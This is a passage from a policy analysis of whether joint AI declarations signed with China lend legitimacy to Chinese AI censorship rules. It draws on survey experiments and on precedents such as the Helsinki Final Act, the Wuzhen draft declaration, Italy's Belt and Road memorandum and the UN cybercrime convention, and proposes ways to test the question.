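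A more general problem with these experiments is that researchers make everyone read the news item, when few people would seek out an article about an AI declaration. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) tested whether this makes a difference. In June 2021 he asked 1,163 Chinese internet users which of three headlines they would like to read about: American criticism of China's COVID-19 response, vaccines for foreign students, or monster movies. He then randomly gave each person either the article on American criticism or the one on monster movies, whatever they had chosen.

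Among the 766 people who had not chosen the criticism, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 points and with local government by 4.8. It also made them about 5 points more likely to call China democratic. He found no clear effect among the 397 who had chosen it. That group was about half as large, so the study could have missed a small change, but the difference between the two groups in support for the government was statistically significant.

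The reluctant readers also became 5 to 6 points more willing to support an independent inquiry into China's early response to the virus. Because they both rallied around the government and wanted more scrutiny of it, the overall effect is hard to describe as either legitimizing or damaging.

This suggests that media prominence matters a lot for AI declarations. An article on an inside page would mostly reach people who already follow technology policy, while a front-page story or a social media push would reach everyone else, who may react quite differently.

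Chinese media do show foreign approval to domestic readers. Fang (2022), in *Praise from the International Community*, searched coverage from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016 in 31 Chinese-language outlets and collected 2,076 favorable quotations from 723 foreign experts. About 41% of the experts were American and 11% were British. The economist Joseph Stiglitz appeared 97 times. Party outlets averaged 67 quotations each, and commercial outlets averaged 45.

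Editors often made the quotations more useful to the Party than the originals. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, for example, argued in a 2014 book that a modern state needs state capacity, the rule of law and democratic accountability. Global Times focused on state capacity and turned it into an argument for "strong government". An editor could do the same to the Bletchley Declaration by quoting its clause on national circumstances and leaving out its mention of human rights.

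The practice has continued since Fang's sample ended. According to China Media Project, Global Times promoted a survey through interviews in which a former Egyptian prime minister and a Pakistani scholar praised Xi Jinping Thought. This evidence shows only that editors supply readers with foreign praise. Fang did not measure whether readers believed it.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Endogenous Popularity (2024)* used experiments in four Russian surveys and found that telling respondents how popular Vladimir Putin was changed their own support for him. If people follow what they think others believe, foreign approval could work similarly. But the respondents learned about the views of other Russians, and a Chinese reader may care much less what the British government thinks.

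*Framing Foreign Aid*, a preregistered experiment by Shen and Huang, tested official Chinese justifications for foreign aid on 2,959 people in China. On average, the justifications did not change support for aid, which was already high. This experiment may be a better guide to AI declarations than the research on human rights, because foreign aid, like AI declarations, is a fairly dull subject on which the government's position faces little public opposition.

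Publicity for a joint text could even draw attention to rights that censors try to suppress. In a 2025 article based on two more survey experiments, Gruffydd-Jones argues that Chinese propaganda about American racial discrimination may have this side effect, because it mentions human rights norms that are normally censored. A newspaper that printed the Paris statement in full would also print the phrase "human rights based", though it could instead summarize the statement and leave the phrase out.

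### Leaders who receive a visit

The best-known evidence that foreign recognition helps a ruler comes from American state visits. In *State Visits and Leader Survival*, Malis and Smith (2021) argue that a president who visits a foreign leader wants something later, such as a trade concession, so the trip is only worth the effort if the host stays in office long enough to deliver it. Opponents therefore conclude that a well-informed foreign government expects the host to survive, and some decide not to mount a challenge.

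A 2019 draft of *State Visits and Leader Survival* uses data on American diplomatic visits from 1960 to 2013. In a 2020 summary, Malis and Smith report that leaders who met the president had a "dramatic" reduction in the risk of losing office that same year. The effect was largest for irregular removals, such as coups, and for unexpected visits. The leaders seem to have given something in return, since they voted more like the United States in the UN General Assembly afterward.

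It is hard to know how much of this the visits caused. Malis and Smith explain in *A global game of diplomacy* (2019) that visitors prefer leaders who are already secure, and these leaders would probably have survived anyway. The larger effect of unexpected visits is some evidence against this explanation. But the White House may have private information that a leader is safe, in which case even an unexpected visit would predict survival without deterring opponents.

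An AI declaration would probably have far less of this effect. A president can make only a limited number of trips, so a visit conveys information about the host. Joining a list of 91 endorsers conveys very little, and no potential challenger would learn how secure Xi Jinping is from the New Delhi Declaration. The US-China agreement in May 2026 to hold AI talks is a closer match because it came out of a state visit, but Trump's presence in Beijing would have produced most of any effect.

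The effect also isn't legitimacy in Hurd's sense, because the opponents in this theory only decide that a challenge would fail.

*Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy (2024)* starts from the observation that leaders value public support from foreign leaders and often make concessions to get it. That fits Beijing's interest in signatures, but leaders can concede too much for support that has little effect.

### Publics in third countries

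A visit can also improve the visitor's reputation among the public in the host country. In *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021) matched visits by 15 leaders from nine countries with opinion surveys in 38 host countries. They compared people who happened to answer the survey just before a visit began with people who answered just after, 32,456 in total. The survey company hadn't planned its interviews around the visits, so the two groups should have been similar in other ways.

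Approval of the visiting leader rose, and rose more when news media covered the accompanying public events. Dartmouth's *Study* (2021), a university news article about the research, lists press conferences, receptions and trips to historic sites as examples. The method's main weakness is that other news can break in the same week, though this should matter less when researchers average over many visits.

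This is fairly good evidence that diplomacy can improve foreigners' opinion of a leader. It doesn't show whether they also come to approve of that leader's laws or vocabulary. Unlike a visit, an AI summit brings dozens of delegations together, and few people in Britain could name China's delegate at Bletchley.

Broadcasts have produced much larger effects. *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience (2025)*, by Daniel Mattingly and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in 19 countries on six continents. According to the news site Domino Theory, a control group watched two nature videos, a second group watched four Chinese videos, a third watched four American ones, and a fourth watched two Chinese and two American videos. Everyone answered questions on a six-point scale before and after watching. The Chinese videos came from a collection of 19,791 CGTN segments, according to Stanford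 SCCEI's *Can China Sell the “China Model” to a Global Audience?*.

According to The Diplomat (2024), 54% of people who had watched the Chinese videos preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 16% of the control group. Preference for China's economic model rose from 30% to 58%. The American videos increased support for the American political model by just 8 points. CSIS thinks this may be partly because most people already preferred it.

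An increase of 38 points is very large for a survey experiment, and it may overstate how much the videos changed people's views. The six-point scale has no midpoint, so moving one step, from slightly preferring America to slightly preferring China, can count as a complete switch. Participants also answered right after watching, when the videos were fresh in their minds, and at home they could have chosen not to watch them.

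Even if the real effect is a fraction of that size, Chinese messages can evidently make China's system more attractive abroad. But four videos that show China's government delivering growth and stability are very different from a few pages of diplomatic prose that never mention China's political system. The result is therefore better evidence about how CGTN could use a declaration than about the effect of signing one. A video that used the Paris statement to present China as a leader in AI safety might persuade some viewers, but the experiment gives no reason to think it would be more persuasive than a video about high-speed trains.

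Experiments in other countries come closer to testing the effect of a foreign endorsement. *Permission to Secede? (2025)* describes a survey in Ukraine before Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022. The researchers varied the hypothetical positions of foreign powers on the Russian-backed separatist movement in the Donbas and found that these could affect support for the movement. Changing which foreign governments back a movement resembles changing which ones sign a declaration. However, Ukrainians had an obvious reason to care which powers supported separatists, and most Kenyans have no such reason to care who joined an AI statement.

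Local politicians can also determine whether a foreign statement changes people's views. Gruffydd-Jones cites an experiment in Turkey by Nikolay Marinov. Foreign criticism of the country's democracy lowered people's opinion of their freedoms only if politicians from their own side agreed with it. Similarly, a declaration might persuade Turkish or Indonesian voters only after a politician they trust has used it to defend a filter.

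How democracies behave at home might also matter. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding and the Decline of Democratic Support Abroad*, a survey experiment in Israel, found that people who read an account of the 2020 US elections as a sign of democratic decline were more supportive of authoritarian government than people who read an account of democratic resilience. The reported comparison is between the two accounts, so it doesn't show which one changed opinions. Still, it suggests that authoritarian methods can gain foreign supporters even when no one signs a declaration with China.

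### Why autocracies sign the torture convention

Human rights treaties are a useful comparison because some governments sign them and then break them. The standard example is the 1984 UN Convention against Torture. Dictatorships that torture are more likely to join it than dictatorships that don't, and political scientists have offered two main explanations.

In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), James Vreeland attributes this to political parties. A dictatorship that allows several parties tolerates some dissent, so more people test the limits, and the government tortures more of them. But the parties also have some power to demand concessions, and joining the convention is an easy one for the government to make. In a one-party state, fewer people dare to defy the government, so it tortures less, and there are no other parties to press it to join.

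*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff, 2011) argues that a ruler who joins the convention and keeps torturing shows opponents how far he will go to stay in power. He could face prosecution if he ever loses power, a risk that only a ruler determined to hold on would accept. The paper's data fit this account, since authoritarian governments that signed lasted longer in office and faced less opposition than those that did not.

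This does not prove that signing AI declarations strengthens repressive governments. In Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory, signing threatens opponents because leaders who risk prosecution by signing show that they are determined to keep power. No court will ever try a Chinese official for violating the Bletchley Declaration, so signing it cannot show that determination. Even if signing did intimidate opponents, that would be a different harm from legitimization.

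Vreeland's account fits China badly too. China's legally permitted minor parties accept the Communist Party's leadership and can't extract concessions from it, yet Beijing ratified the torture convention in 1988. It presumably had other reasons, such as its image abroad. Both studies also share a problem with the research on visits. Governments choose whether to sign, so a ruler who signs may differ from one who refuses in ways that also affect how long he stays in power.

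### Counting articles that use a declaration

None of this evidence covers AI declarations, so someone would have to test their effect directly. The easiest test is to count how often Chinese state media use them to defend China's AI rules. Fang's study is a good model. His software picked out names that appeared within ten characters of a word such as "professor", and he and three assistants removed duplicates and irrelevant results by hand. A researcher could search similar outlets for the Chinese name of each declaration, then have two people independently classify every article.

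An article should count only if it names a Chinese AI rule and presents foreign agreement as a reason to accept it. Most articles would just report that a summit took place, and one that only praises the Paris statement would not count either.

The count also needs something to compare it with. If 1,000 articles defended the chatbot rules, and 5 of them cited a declaration while 200 cited the EU's AI Act or a foreign professor, the declarations would be a minor part of the propaganda that editors could easily do without. Fang's figures can't be used to calculate such shares because he removed critical quotations from his collection.

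Several things could make the count misleading:

- Dozens of outlets may print the same Xinhua story, so 30 articles can reflect one editorial decision.
- New Chinese rules and international summits sometimes coincide. TC260 published its draft refusal tests shortly before Bletchley, and officials would have promoted them that autumn in any case.
- Articles about foreign countries depend on the state of diplomatic relations. Gruffydd-Jones found that People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, reported far more American human rights criticism in the four weeks after a crisis with the United States and less in the four weeks after an official Chinese visit there. Governments also tend to sign AI texts when relations are good, so friendly coverage might have increased without the signature.

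A low count would be more informative than a high one. If even state media don't use a declaration to defend the rules, few citizens are likely to encounter that argument, whereas a high count would show only that Beijing finds declarations useful.

### Tracking clauses in other countries' laws

Researchers could also test for effects on policy by searching AI laws and drafts from third countries for distinctive features of China's rules, such as a ban on chatbot output that harms national unity, a registry that companies must join before launch, or a minimum refusal rate. Ordinary phrases like "safe AI" would be useless because they could have come from anywhere.

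The obvious comparison is between countries that joined a declaration and countries that did not. If the share of joiners with such clauses rose from 10% to 25% over three years, while the share of non-joiners with them rose from 10% to 20%, the estimated effect of joining would be 5 percentage points (15 minus 10). This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the declaration.

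That assumption is doubtful because some countries were already copying Chinese rules. Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law in 2018 that many observers compared with China's 2017 law, so a similar AI law there would be weak evidence of a summit's influence. A researcher could exclude such countries, or match each country that joined with one that didn't but had similar internet laws before 2023. But there are fewer than 200 countries, and these adjustments might leave only a few dozen to compare, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

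The comparison also has a deeper flaw. Critics worry that a signature by Britain or France will influence other governments. Every government can see that signature, so it could influence Kenya whether or not Kenya itself joined. The two UN resolutions of 2024 passed by consensus, so there is no group of countries that stayed out to compare against.

It would probably be better to compare clauses than countries. Some Chinese ideas, such as leaving each state to classify AI risks under its own laws, have close equivalents in texts that democracies joined, while others, such as refusal quotas, do not. If laws in third countries adopted the shared ideas faster after 2023, but refusal quotas spread no faster than before, the joint texts might have helped the shared ideas spread.

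Even then, a clause could have reached a country by another route. Wang notes that the same emphases and omissions recur in China's own policy documents and in its cooperation agreements with other governments. A ministry that signed one of those agreements would have had the Chinese wording without the British summit. It could also have got the wording from Chinese vendors or training courses. To learn which text the drafters used, researchers would need to read drafting records and interview officials, though the interviews may mislead them, because an official who copied a censorship rule from China may prefer to credit the summit.

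### Changing the signatories in a survey

A survey experiment avoids most of these problems because the researcher decides at random who sees which signatories. People in, say, Kenya, Indonesia and Brazil would read the same short summary of an AI declaration, with one of these lists:

- China and nine other authoritarian governments
- China, four other authoritarian governments and five democracies, including the UK and France
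- ten democracies, without China

Every list has ten names, so that respondents don't take a longer list as a sign of a more important text. All respondents then read a description of China's chatbot rules and say whether their own country should adopt something similar. The most important comparison is between the first two groups, since it shows the effect of adding democracies' names to China's. The third group shows whether people simply like declarations that democracies sign. Respondents should also say what they think the declaration endorses, because critics assume that people read more into it than it contains.

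The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 50% of the first group would adopt the rules, and that the researcher wants to detect an increase to 53% in the second. Three points is a reasonable target given the small gaps that Lundgren and Tallberg found for who regulates and at what level. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. These choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

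n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

A common correction for yes-or-no answers raises this to about 4,400 people per group. Three groups would require 13,200 people in each country, nearly as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed in the seven countries they studied combined. Detecting a smaller change, of 1.5 points, would take about four times as many people. Testing whether the effect is 3 points larger in Kenya than in Indonesia would take about 8,700 people per group in each country.

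By comparison, the 2016 experiment in China had about 400 people in each of its three groups. With a yes-or-no question, groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. A more detailed answer scale makes a study more precise, but small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the experiment's 6.6- and 7.7-point results should be treated with some caution. A null result from a survey of that size would also be almost no evidence against a 3-point effect.

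Even with random assignment, a respondent who sees Britain on the list may assume that the declaration protects free speech, and may approve of it for that reason. That assumption might be the misreading critics fear, or it might lead people to reject Chinese rules more firmly, so the researcher needs the question about what the text covers to tell the two apart. Participants also have to read the list of names, which few people would do otherwise. As with the COVID-19 study, it would help to ask them beforehand whether they would choose to read such an article.

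In China, a survey company probably could not ask whether censorship of chatbots is acceptable. A question about labels on AI-generated pictures would be safer, but it would cover the part of China's rules that critics object to least.

Officials in third countries are even harder to study. No country has 4,400 officials who write AI rules, let alone 13,200. A conjoint survey could collect more data from a small group by having each official judge a dozen pairs of proposals, with the signatories varying each time. But officials know what their ministers think of China, and might well answer with their government's position instead of their own.

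## What happened when democracies signed earlier texts with authoritarian states?

Nobody has run such tests on an AI declaration, but democracies were signing texts with authoritarian governments long before AI was on the agenda. Critics of those texts often predicted that a democratic signature would make repression respectable, and enough time has passed to check whether it did.

### The Helsinki Final Act

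On August 1, 1975, the leaders of 35 states signed the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe in Helsinki. The signatories were the United States, Canada and almost every European country, including the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference since the 1950s, mainly to get the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. It got promises that states would treat frontiers as inviolable and would not intervene in each other's internal affairs. In return, Western European governments got a principle on respect for human rights and a chapter on family reunification, travel and access to information. The Final Act was not a treaty and was not legally binding.

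Many Americans thought this was a terrible trade. A Wall Street Journal editorial urged President Ford not to go, Ronald Reagan said that all Americans should oppose the agreement, and the exiled novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn called it a betrayal of Eastern Europe. Critics feared that a Western signature would make Soviet control of the region look normal and permanent. The Final Act's principles on human rights and non-intervention also seemed to conflict, since a government could call any complaint about its prisons an intervention. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, recalls that many people assumed non-intervention would prevail in such a conflict.

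Soviet newspapers printed the whole Helsinki Final Act, including its promises on human rights. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, which collected reports of violations and sent them to the governments that had signed. In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents, including the playwright Václav Havel, cited the Final Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. Americans founded Helsinki Watch in 1978 to support these groups, and it later became Human Rights Watch.

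*The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001) makes the best-known argument that signing the Helsinki Final Act helped bring down communism. Thomas interviewed dozens of officials and activists, and he argues that the Act changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave opposition forces a common platform. A Czech who demanded free expression could say she was only asking her government to keep its word. The signatories had also agreed to meet again, and at conferences in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna, Western diplomats could raise the cases of people in prison. Communist governments wanted trade and credit from the West, so they had some reason to care.

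The effect was slow, and the activists suffered greatly for their work. Soviet police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp and five in internal exile. By September 1982 only three members of the Moscow group were still active and free, and they disbanded it. Anyone judging the Final Act then would probably have agreed with its critics.

Other scholars credit different causes for what came next. Archie Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) puts most weight on Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and chose reform. In *Uncivil Society* (2009), Stephen Kotkin argues that organized opposition was tiny almost everywhere except Poland. He attributes the collapse of the communist establishments to their incompetence, their heavy debts to the West, and Gorbachev's refusal to send troops to rescue them. Some historians also doubt that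 human rights were a Western idea that spread to the Eastern bloc, since communist governments had long claimed to champion rights, mainly social and economic ones.

Kotkin's account and Thomas's are partly compatible. Debt and Gorbachev's restraint may explain why the regimes fell, while the Final Act helps explain why people like Havel had a program and an international reputation by then. How much the Final Act added is still uncertain. Either way, the critics' prediction did badly, because Soviet control of Eastern Europe ended within 15 years and the promise of inviolable frontiers did not save it.

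### The declaration that nobody adopted in Wuzhen

Guests refused to sign a text at China's first World Internet Conference, held in Wuzhen in November 2014. Before it opened, Amnesty International warned that Beijing seemed eager to promote its domestic internet rules as a global model, according to *Amnesty feels 'chill' from China Internet meeting* (2014).

The organizers slipped a nine-point draft declaration under hotel doors overnight. One point was respect for "internet sovereignty", an idea much like the digital sovereignty in the BRICS statement. Many guests had already checked out by then, according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees hotel room doors*. If the plan had worked, the organizers could have claimed the agreement of people who had left before the draft arrived.

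Some of those who remained objected. Izumi Aizu, a civil society guest from Japan, emailed the organizers that he had enjoyed the conference and agreed with its theme, but wanted to record a reservation about the declaration. He first complained that he had received the draft in the middle of the night. The American internet scholar Milton Mueller circulated the email to colleagues the next week (Mueller (2014), in *Community Statement Presented at Wuzhen Summit*). Chang (2014), reporting from Beijing, wrote that the organizers dropped the declaration after overseas attendees revolted. The Register's *Culture CLASH* (2014) published the text with a note that nobody had adopted it.

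A commentary in HuffPost described the draft as an attempt to co-opt Western participants. If so, it failed, and the guests suffered very little for refusing. The conference became an annual event, and Apple's chief executive spoke there in 2017.

Beijing did not give up the idea after the refusal. Xi Jinping attended the second conference in December 2015, which produced the Wuzhen Initiative. DigiChina's translation of the *Wuzhen Initiative* opens by mentioning more than 2,000 representatives from over 120 countries, which makes the attendees sound like supporters, although attending a conference does not mean agreeing with it. The World Internet Conference's *Network Sovereignty* (2019), a paper carried on the conference's website, defines network sovereignty as a state's supreme power over its networks, including the information on them.

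Refusing to sign denied China a useful document but did not stop the campaign behind it. The comparison with AI summits is also limited because most of the guests worked for companies or civic groups and had no negotiated deal to protect. A diplomat who rejects a text at the last minute may lose several months' work on other clauses.

### Italy's Belt and Road memorandum

Italy signed a memorandum of understanding with China on the Belt and Road Initiative in March 2019, during Xi's visit to Rome. The two governments agreed to cooperate on ports, transport, energy and finance, but under the text neither took on any legal or financial obligation. The memorandum had a five-year term and would renew automatically unless one government gave three months' notice.

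A spokesman for the US National Security Council said that Italy had no need to lend legitimacy to China's "vanity project", and the council predicted that Italians would gain nothing. Many European officials were annoyed too, because the European Commission had called China a "systemic rival" less than two weeks earlier.

Italy's signature gave Beijing its only endorsement of the Belt and Road from a member of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies. A month later, Xi hosted a Belt and Road summit, which the Italian prime minister attended. China could now present the initiative as more than a program for poor countries, at a time when critics were accusing it of leaving borrowers with too much debt.

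Italy stayed quiet about repression in Xinjiang in 2019, probably more because its governing coalition wanted Chinese business than because it had signed a Belt and Road memorandum. In July of that year, 22 mostly Western states wrote to the UN Human Rights Council to criticize mass detention in Xinjiang, and Italy did not join them. Luxembourg and New Zealand did, although they had also signed Belt and Road agreements. Italy joined a similar statement in October 2020, while its memorandum was still in force.

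Italy's economic gains were disappointing. Its exports to China rose from about €13 billion in 2019 to €16.4 billion in 2022, while imports from China rose from about €32 billion to €57.5 billion. France and Germany sold China much more without signing such a memorandum. The memorandum did not prevent later Italian governments from using their powers over foreign investment to block several Chinese takeovers.

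By 2023 Italy's defense minister was calling the decision to join the Belt and Road Initiative "atrocious", and in December Italy gave notice that it would leave. It did so in a private note and made no speech about human rights. China had just started letting Italians visit without a visa and continued to do so. The following July, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to Beijing and signed a three-year cooperation plan. By contrast, China blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. China evidently treats a challenge over Taiwan as far more serious than a country letting its Belt and Road memorandum lapse.

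Leaving the Belt and Road memorandum did Italy little visible harm, although nobody knows what business it might have lost. The exit turned a success for China into an embarrassment. Commentators mostly conclude that the memorandum had more symbolic than economic value, and it lost much of that symbolic value once Italy publicly regretted signing it.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

For critics of joint AI texts, the most worrying of the four precedents is the UN cybercrime treaty, which is the newest and the only one that will legally bind states. Russia proposed the treaty in 2017, as Anjum (2025) recounts in *Dispatch from Hanoi*. Two years later the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, over the objections of the United States and the European Union. Russia and China disliked the existing Budapest Convention, which European states had drafted with the United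 States, Canada and Japan, and wanted a broader treaty with more regard for sovereignty.

The democracies lost the vote, then joined the talks to limit the damage. During the talks, China proposed criminalizing the "dissemination of false information". According to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes 'dissemination of false information'*, Western states would probably see this as an attempt to legitimize China's control of what people read online. The final list of offenses omits the proposed crime and mostly covers hacking, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

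Democracies also won safeguards, and Iran forced votes on deleting several of them in August 2024. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records which states voted for each deletion.

| Safeguard | For deletion | Against | Abstained | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 6(2): no reading of the convention may permit the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 | Abstained | For deletion |
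| Art. 24: limits and oversight for police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 | No vote recorded | For deletion |
| Art. 40(22): a state may refuse to help prosecute someone for reasons such as political opinion | 25 | 109 | 17 | For deletion | For deletion |

The first of these clauses is a general statement about rights, and China let it pass. China voted against the third, which gives another government a specific reason to refuse a request from Beijing. Chinese diplomats seem to object less to human rights language when it has no practical effect, which fits China's willingness to co-sponsor an unenforceable UN resolution on AI. India, a democracy, voted to delete both clauses.

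The committee kept all the safeguards and then approved the convention without a vote. The General Assembly did the same in December 2024.

Rights groups still urged states not to sign the convention, mainly because of its rules on evidence. A state that joins must gather digital evidence for police and prosecutors abroad who are investigating a "serious crime", and that term covers every offense with a maximum sentence of four years or more. Each country decides which acts carry such a sentence. In China, a person who publishes an essay calling for multiparty elections can be prosecuted for inciting subversion of state power, which has a maximum sentence of more than four years. Chinese police could then use the treaty to ask another country for the writer's emails.

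A German court would presumably refuse such a request, but a government that jails its own critics might not, and the treaty would give it a respectable reason to help. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, warned of a "permission structure" for cross-border surveillance in its *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), signed by 19 groups, adds that the convention has no way to suspend a state that systematically violates rights. It also lacks adequate protection for journalists and for researchers who look for security flaws.

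In *EU Member States Should Vote No UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), 29 organizations and experts also warned that EU backing would contribute to the treaty's "swift and broad ratification". Signatures came quickly. According to the United Nations, the EU and 71 states signed at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists France, the UK, Australia and Brazil among them, alongside China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lai (2026), in *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*, reported Indonesia's signature that September. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

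Ratification has been much slower than signing. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reports 95 signatories in early November 2026 but only three ratifications, by Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Even Russia was still working through its domestic procedures in October.

Qatar's ratification is a warning to democracies that accepted police powers they disliked in exchange for rules against online abuse. Qatar entered a reservation rejecting Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images, but it did not reject the articles on surveillance and evidence. It considers the three rejected articles contrary to Islamic law and its social values.

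Russia has already gained some prestige from the UN cybercrime convention. Before the signing ceremony, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said Russia would "certainly be pleased", according to BSS's *UN members to sign cybercrime treaty opposed by rights groups*. *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, cites a prosecutor's count of 95 signatories and credits his office with the idea for the convention. This is the kind of publicity that critics expect from joint AI texts, though it doesn't show that anyone now approves of Russian internet law.

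A bigger problem for the signatories is that negotiations are continuing. When governments approved the convention, they also agreed to negotiate a supplementary protocol covering more crimes, starting two years after adoption. China has now revived an old proposal in a new form. It wants a crime of intentionally spreading false information with AI, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). Such a clause would come much closer to endorsing content control than anything in the Bletchley or Paris texts, because officials could apply it to true reports that they label "rumors". Russia's draft is broader and covers "extremism" and statements about history.

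Democracies are resisting the addition of new crimes to the UN Cybercrime Convention through a protocol. The EU wants evidence of a gap in the law before any crime is added, and the UK, Norway and New Zealand take similar positions. The United States calls the protocol talks premature, as Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports. Democracies also have some time, because the convention needs at least 60 parties before a protocol can be considered for adoption. If the parties cannot agree, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority.

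Under that voting rule, a democracy that ratifies brings the total closer to 60 but gains a vote against bad additions. If it stays out, it keeps its name off the treaty but leaves the decision to others. No court has yet applied the convention, so lawyers can only argue about its risks. It is too early to tell whether the democracies limited the damage or helped a Russian project succeed.

### What separated the costly texts from the useful one

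The cybercrime convention was more dangerous than the other three texts because it is a binding treaty. Police and prosecutors can act on it even if nobody's opinion of Russia or China improves, so the harm does not depend on the chain of misreadings that critics of declarations describe. The Final Act was useful even though it was not binding, because Orlov and Havel relied on embarrassment rather than courts. On this evidence, a non-binding text limits the worst outcome and can still lead to a good one.

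Helsinki was also the only one of the four texts with a human rights clause that ordinary people went on to use. The cybercrime convention also has human rights clauses, and its preamble mentions the role of civil society, but the Vietnamese government was jailing people for online criticism while it hosted the signing. Wuzhen's draft and Italy's memorandum gave activists little or nothing to cite.

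A clause alone is probably not enough. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin joined Roosevelt and Churchill in a declaration that promised free elections in the countries they had liberated. He ignored it, and the three governments had no regular meetings where he could be made to answer for the result. The Final Act provided for such meetings, and Thomas attributes much of its effect to them.

Governments are now fighting over this point in the cybercrime convention. Tennant's *Deadlock United Nations cybercrime treaty* describes how the committee preparing the follow-up conferences stalled over whether non-governmental groups may take part. According to Anjum and Abdalla, some of the proposals would also restrict references to conditions in specific countries. If those proposals pass, a campaigner could attend a meeting about evidence sharing but not be free to mention a journalist whose messages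 the police had obtained. The meetings in Belgrade and Madrid would have achieved very little under such a rule.

AI summits have no comparable review. Each host since Bletchley has chosen a new theme and drafted a new statement, and the summits have no session for asking governments whether they kept the promises in the last one. The public therefore gets a new list of signatories every year or so, but no record of whether they complied. The lack of review benefits China, and also democracies that don't want to discuss the software their own police use.

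The option to leave mattered most in Italy's case. The agreement's fixed term gave the government a date on which it could withdraw with some paperwork, and it did. A state can also leave the cybercrime convention with a year's notice, but by then its police may depend on the cooperation. An AI declaration has no formal exit. A government can publicly disown one at any time, but it has no obvious occasion to do so, and the old list of signatories stays online.

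These lessons come from only four cases. Only one involves a useful text, and historians still argue about that case. They are better for explaining how a signature can do harm or good than for predicting how often it will.

### Could anyone in China use an AI declaration this way?

Chinese activists have tried something close to the Helsinki strategy. In December 2008, about 300 of them published Charter 08, a call for free expression and competitive elections modeled on Charter 77. Charter 08 pointed out that the Chinese government had signed two UN human rights covenants and added human rights to the constitution. Thousands more signed online before censors removed it. A court sentenced Liu Xiaobo, one of its main drafters, to 11 years in prison for inciting subversion. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in custody in 2017.

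The repression has since become more systematic. Police questioned or detained around 300 human rights lawyers and activists in a campaign that began in July 2015. Since 2017, foreign charities have had to register with the police to work in China, which makes it hard for a group like Helsinki Watch to support anyone there. A lawyer who founded a group to monitor China's compliance with the UN's 2024 resolution on AI would probably soon be detained.

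The Soviet Union jailed its Helsinki monitors too, so repression alone doesn't mean that Chinese activists couldn't make use of a signed declaration. But the monitors had advantages that Chinese activists lack. Foreign radio stations broadcast their reports back into the country, and groups in Poland and Czechoslovakia survived when the Moscow group did not. Their governments also owed money to Western banks and wanted to borrow more. China is a creditor, and its censors can remove a petition within minutes. Because of the refusal tests, chatbots there might also refuse to tell people what their government had promised.

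An AI text with strong rights language may therefore be more useful outside China. KICTANet in Kenya and the Tifa Foundation in Indonesia, two of the groups behind the joint statement on cybercrime, operate openly and already read such documents closely. Like a blogger in Vietnam, they could quote such a text to challenge a keyword filter, though they would not always win. Tifa had asked states not to sign the cybercrime convention, but Indonesia signed it.

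## Which drafting choices limit what a signature endorses?

Diplomats negotiating with China can limit what they appear to endorse by narrowing the wording, putting their objections on record, or avoiding a common text. Most of these methods are decades old, and nearly all require giving something up in the negotiation.

### Narrowing the subject

The most direct way to limit what a signature endorses is to name the dangers the declaration addresses. A government could cite a declaration on "safe AI" to justify censoring whatever it considers unsafe, but it would find almost nothing to cite in one on AI-designed pathogens. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is an extreme case, since its only commitment is to keep the decision to use them under human control.

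The Bletchley Declaration only partly limits what a signature endorses. It focuses on the most capable models and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, but it adds disinformation in the same sentence. Leaving disinformation out would have given censors less text to cite in their defense.

A narrow text leaves out what many governments want. Poorer countries mostly want training and computing power, so a summit of 90 delegations can hardly adopt a text that covers only pathogens. Two governments can agree on one more easily. When Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold AI talks with Washington, the South China Morning Post reported that both were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. But a text that names the weapon is safer than one that names the kind of person who might use it, because the sample questions behind one Chinese AI standard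 treat academic research and public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

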